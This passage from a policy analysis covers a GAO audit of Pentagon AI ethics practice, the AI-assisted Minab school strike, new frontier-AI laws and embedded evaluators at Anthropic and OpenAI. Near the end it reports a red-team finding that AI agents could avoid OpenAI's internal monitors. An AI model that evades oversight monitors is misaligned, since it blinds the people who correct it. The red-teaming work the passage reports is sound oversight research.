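The audit covered only ten projects. GAO was told of 378 AI projects across the department, and officials thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of the department's projects, at the 95 percent confidence level. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have decided how to monitor the finished system. The answers also came from officials describing their own work.

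The GAO audit can't show whether practice got worse after the ethical principles disappeared from the strategy. Its survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and Hegseth did not sign the strategy that left out the principles until the following January. Although GAO updated its project descriptions until March 2026, the survey answers describe the department under the older strategy. The staffing figure comes from after the change, but the audit gives no earlier count of filled posts to compare it with.

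### Practice while the principles were still in the text

The survey is much better evidence of how well the Pentagon applied its principles while its strategy still endorsed responsible AI. By then, the five principles were more than five years old and the tenets four, yet four of the ten teams had no requirements that matched the tenets.

The Responsible AI Working Council, created in May 2021 as the permanent forum for such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The gap began under Biden, more than a year before Hegseth's memorandum, and ended under Trump. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, so some of the work that displaced the council served a similar purpose. But Joint Staff officials told GAO that they had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 Pathway during the gap, and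 Air Force officials struggled to learn how other parts of the department worked. The council still has no charter, so no rule sets how often it must meet.

By April 2026, the CDAO's records showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete. Hegseth's strategy was only three months old, so most of that backlog must have built up before it.

Earlier audits found similar gaps:

- In June 2023 GAO reported that the department needed department-wide guidance on buying AI.
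- In December 2023 GAO recommended that the department fully define and identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to finish part of this work by March 2027, and had given GAO no further update by September 2025.
- The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two documents meant to set out the CDAO's authority and the department's AI policy were still drafts in June 2024. As a result, the rest of the department did not clearly know what the CDAO was responsible for.

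Civilian agencies had comparable problems under Biden. GAO reviewed 23 of them and found that their AI inventories were incomplete and that legally required guidance had not been issued. An agency cannot reliably test or monitor a system that is missing from its inventory.

The principles may still have had some effect. Hicks cited them in 2023 as a reason for caution about commercial language models. The surveyed teams had also set up oversight bodies, though some existed mainly in guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told Eisner that people building these tools understood the tenets to be important, even though the tenets came from a memo and not "a department instruction".

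Her distinction helps explain the uneven results. A manager short of time will probably do what an instruction requires before what a memo encourages. This makes the line in Directive 3000.09 that applies the ethical principles to weapons stronger. But GAO's published answers do not separate projects under the directive from other projects, so it is unclear from them whether the line made a difference.

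### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 deaths. US forces used the Maven targeting platform, made by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

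The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, repainted in bright colours and given playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a tool with no link to the official target database, and that commanders never received the note.

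People familiar with the campaign disagree about AI's part in what followed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. In their account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed target that analysts had chosen in advance. Comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, might have revealed the school, so on this view more automation could have prevented the strike.

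Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but argues that AI turned it into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The Arms Control Association calls AI's role unclear, but reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated target list.

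These accounts can both be right, since the label was wrong before any software used it and haste may have kept anyone from correcting it. They differ on whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. The Decoder's account suggests that it might not have, because staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays contrary evidence from three CNN sources, who said that officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts about it. If they are right, people chose to go ahead despite the software's alerts. But the sources are anonymous, and none of the documents is public.

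The strike could meet a narrow test of human control. A missile sent to a building that people selected in advance is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, and military leaders say a person always makes the final decision. But meaningful human control also requires that person to understand the target, and someone who approves a strike on a "naval facility" without knowing that it is a school does not, however much authority they have. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, which makes such control harder to ensure.

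Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. This concerned him more than whether a human or a machine decides. An AI tool that copies the existing procedure can repeat the mistake faster. He wants militaries to check the results of their strikes and to ask suppliers for features that help prevent civilian harm, which he said they rarely do.

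Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Decoder says Claude was part of the system that suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. In June, Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He added that its use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed human.

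Amodei's answer shows a weakness in Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. The limit does not cover a model that helps draw up a target list too long for people to check properly.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike on a school in Iran, O'Connor reported. In March, a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which relayed the New York Times. An independent investigation began the same month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites CNN. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

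Even a full report might not establish what AI did. Airwars' separate investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. If so, the records do not connect the software to the strikes, and the military lacks the traceability that the Pentagon's principles call for.

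The strike is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the ethical principles from the strategy. It happened only seven weeks after Hegseth signed his memorandum, but the mistaken label was years old. The analyst's 2019 note predated the principles. Officials then failed to correct the database during the six years the principles were in place, although an ordinary target list may not have counted as AI, in which case the principles would not have applied to it.

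### Commitments that returned as law

Some commitments that governments and companies weakened or dropped now have counterparts in legislation. Four laws contain the main duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | When they start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
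| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The New York duties apply to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of such developers. The European Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next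 Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

The reporting rules restore part of what Trump ended when he rescinded Biden's order on AI. But they do not replace the order's requirement that developers submit test results, which could reveal a danger before it harmed anyone. Incident reports arrive after an accident, when they are useful for preventing another.

The Illinois audits may be the largest gain. Anthropic weakened its published plans for outside security audits in 2026, and the companies that signed Trump's accord made only voluntary promises to use auditors. From 2028, a large developer will not be able to drop the Illinois audit by rewriting its framework. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors examine the safeguards themselves or only the paperwork about them.

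Since February 2025, the EU act has also banned some uses of AI outright, including building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. In the same month, Google deleted its own ban on surveillance that violates international norms. The EU ban is narrower than Google's was, but Google cannot repeal it. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not replace Google's ban on weapons or the limits that Anthropic sought from the Pentagon.

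None of the four laws restores Anthropic's old promise to pause. California comes closest, because its law requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. A promise to pause would be binding while it was in that framework, but the developer can remove the promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for legal compliance, so it is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in their main frameworks.

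### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have sometimes acted on principles after dropping them. Google withdrew from a contest to build drone swarms a year after it deleted its weapons ban, and Anthropic delayed training a model nine months after it gave up its duty to pause. Each was a single voluntary decision. OpenAI's silence about enforcing its old ban on military use suggests that written rules were not always enforced.

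Outsiders need to watch a company for longer to judge its habits. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow this in late 2026, on different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

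OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which a reader of the company's published framework could not have discovered. OpenAI has since started to monitor those runs for its most capable models.

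Permitted redactions could still hide the most important evidence, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The details that Anthropic withheld from other developers would also help an outsider decide whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds.

Because the scope is agreed, an evaluator invited to study monitoring may never see how managers decide that a model is ready for release. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, especially if the company has stopped following its own rules.
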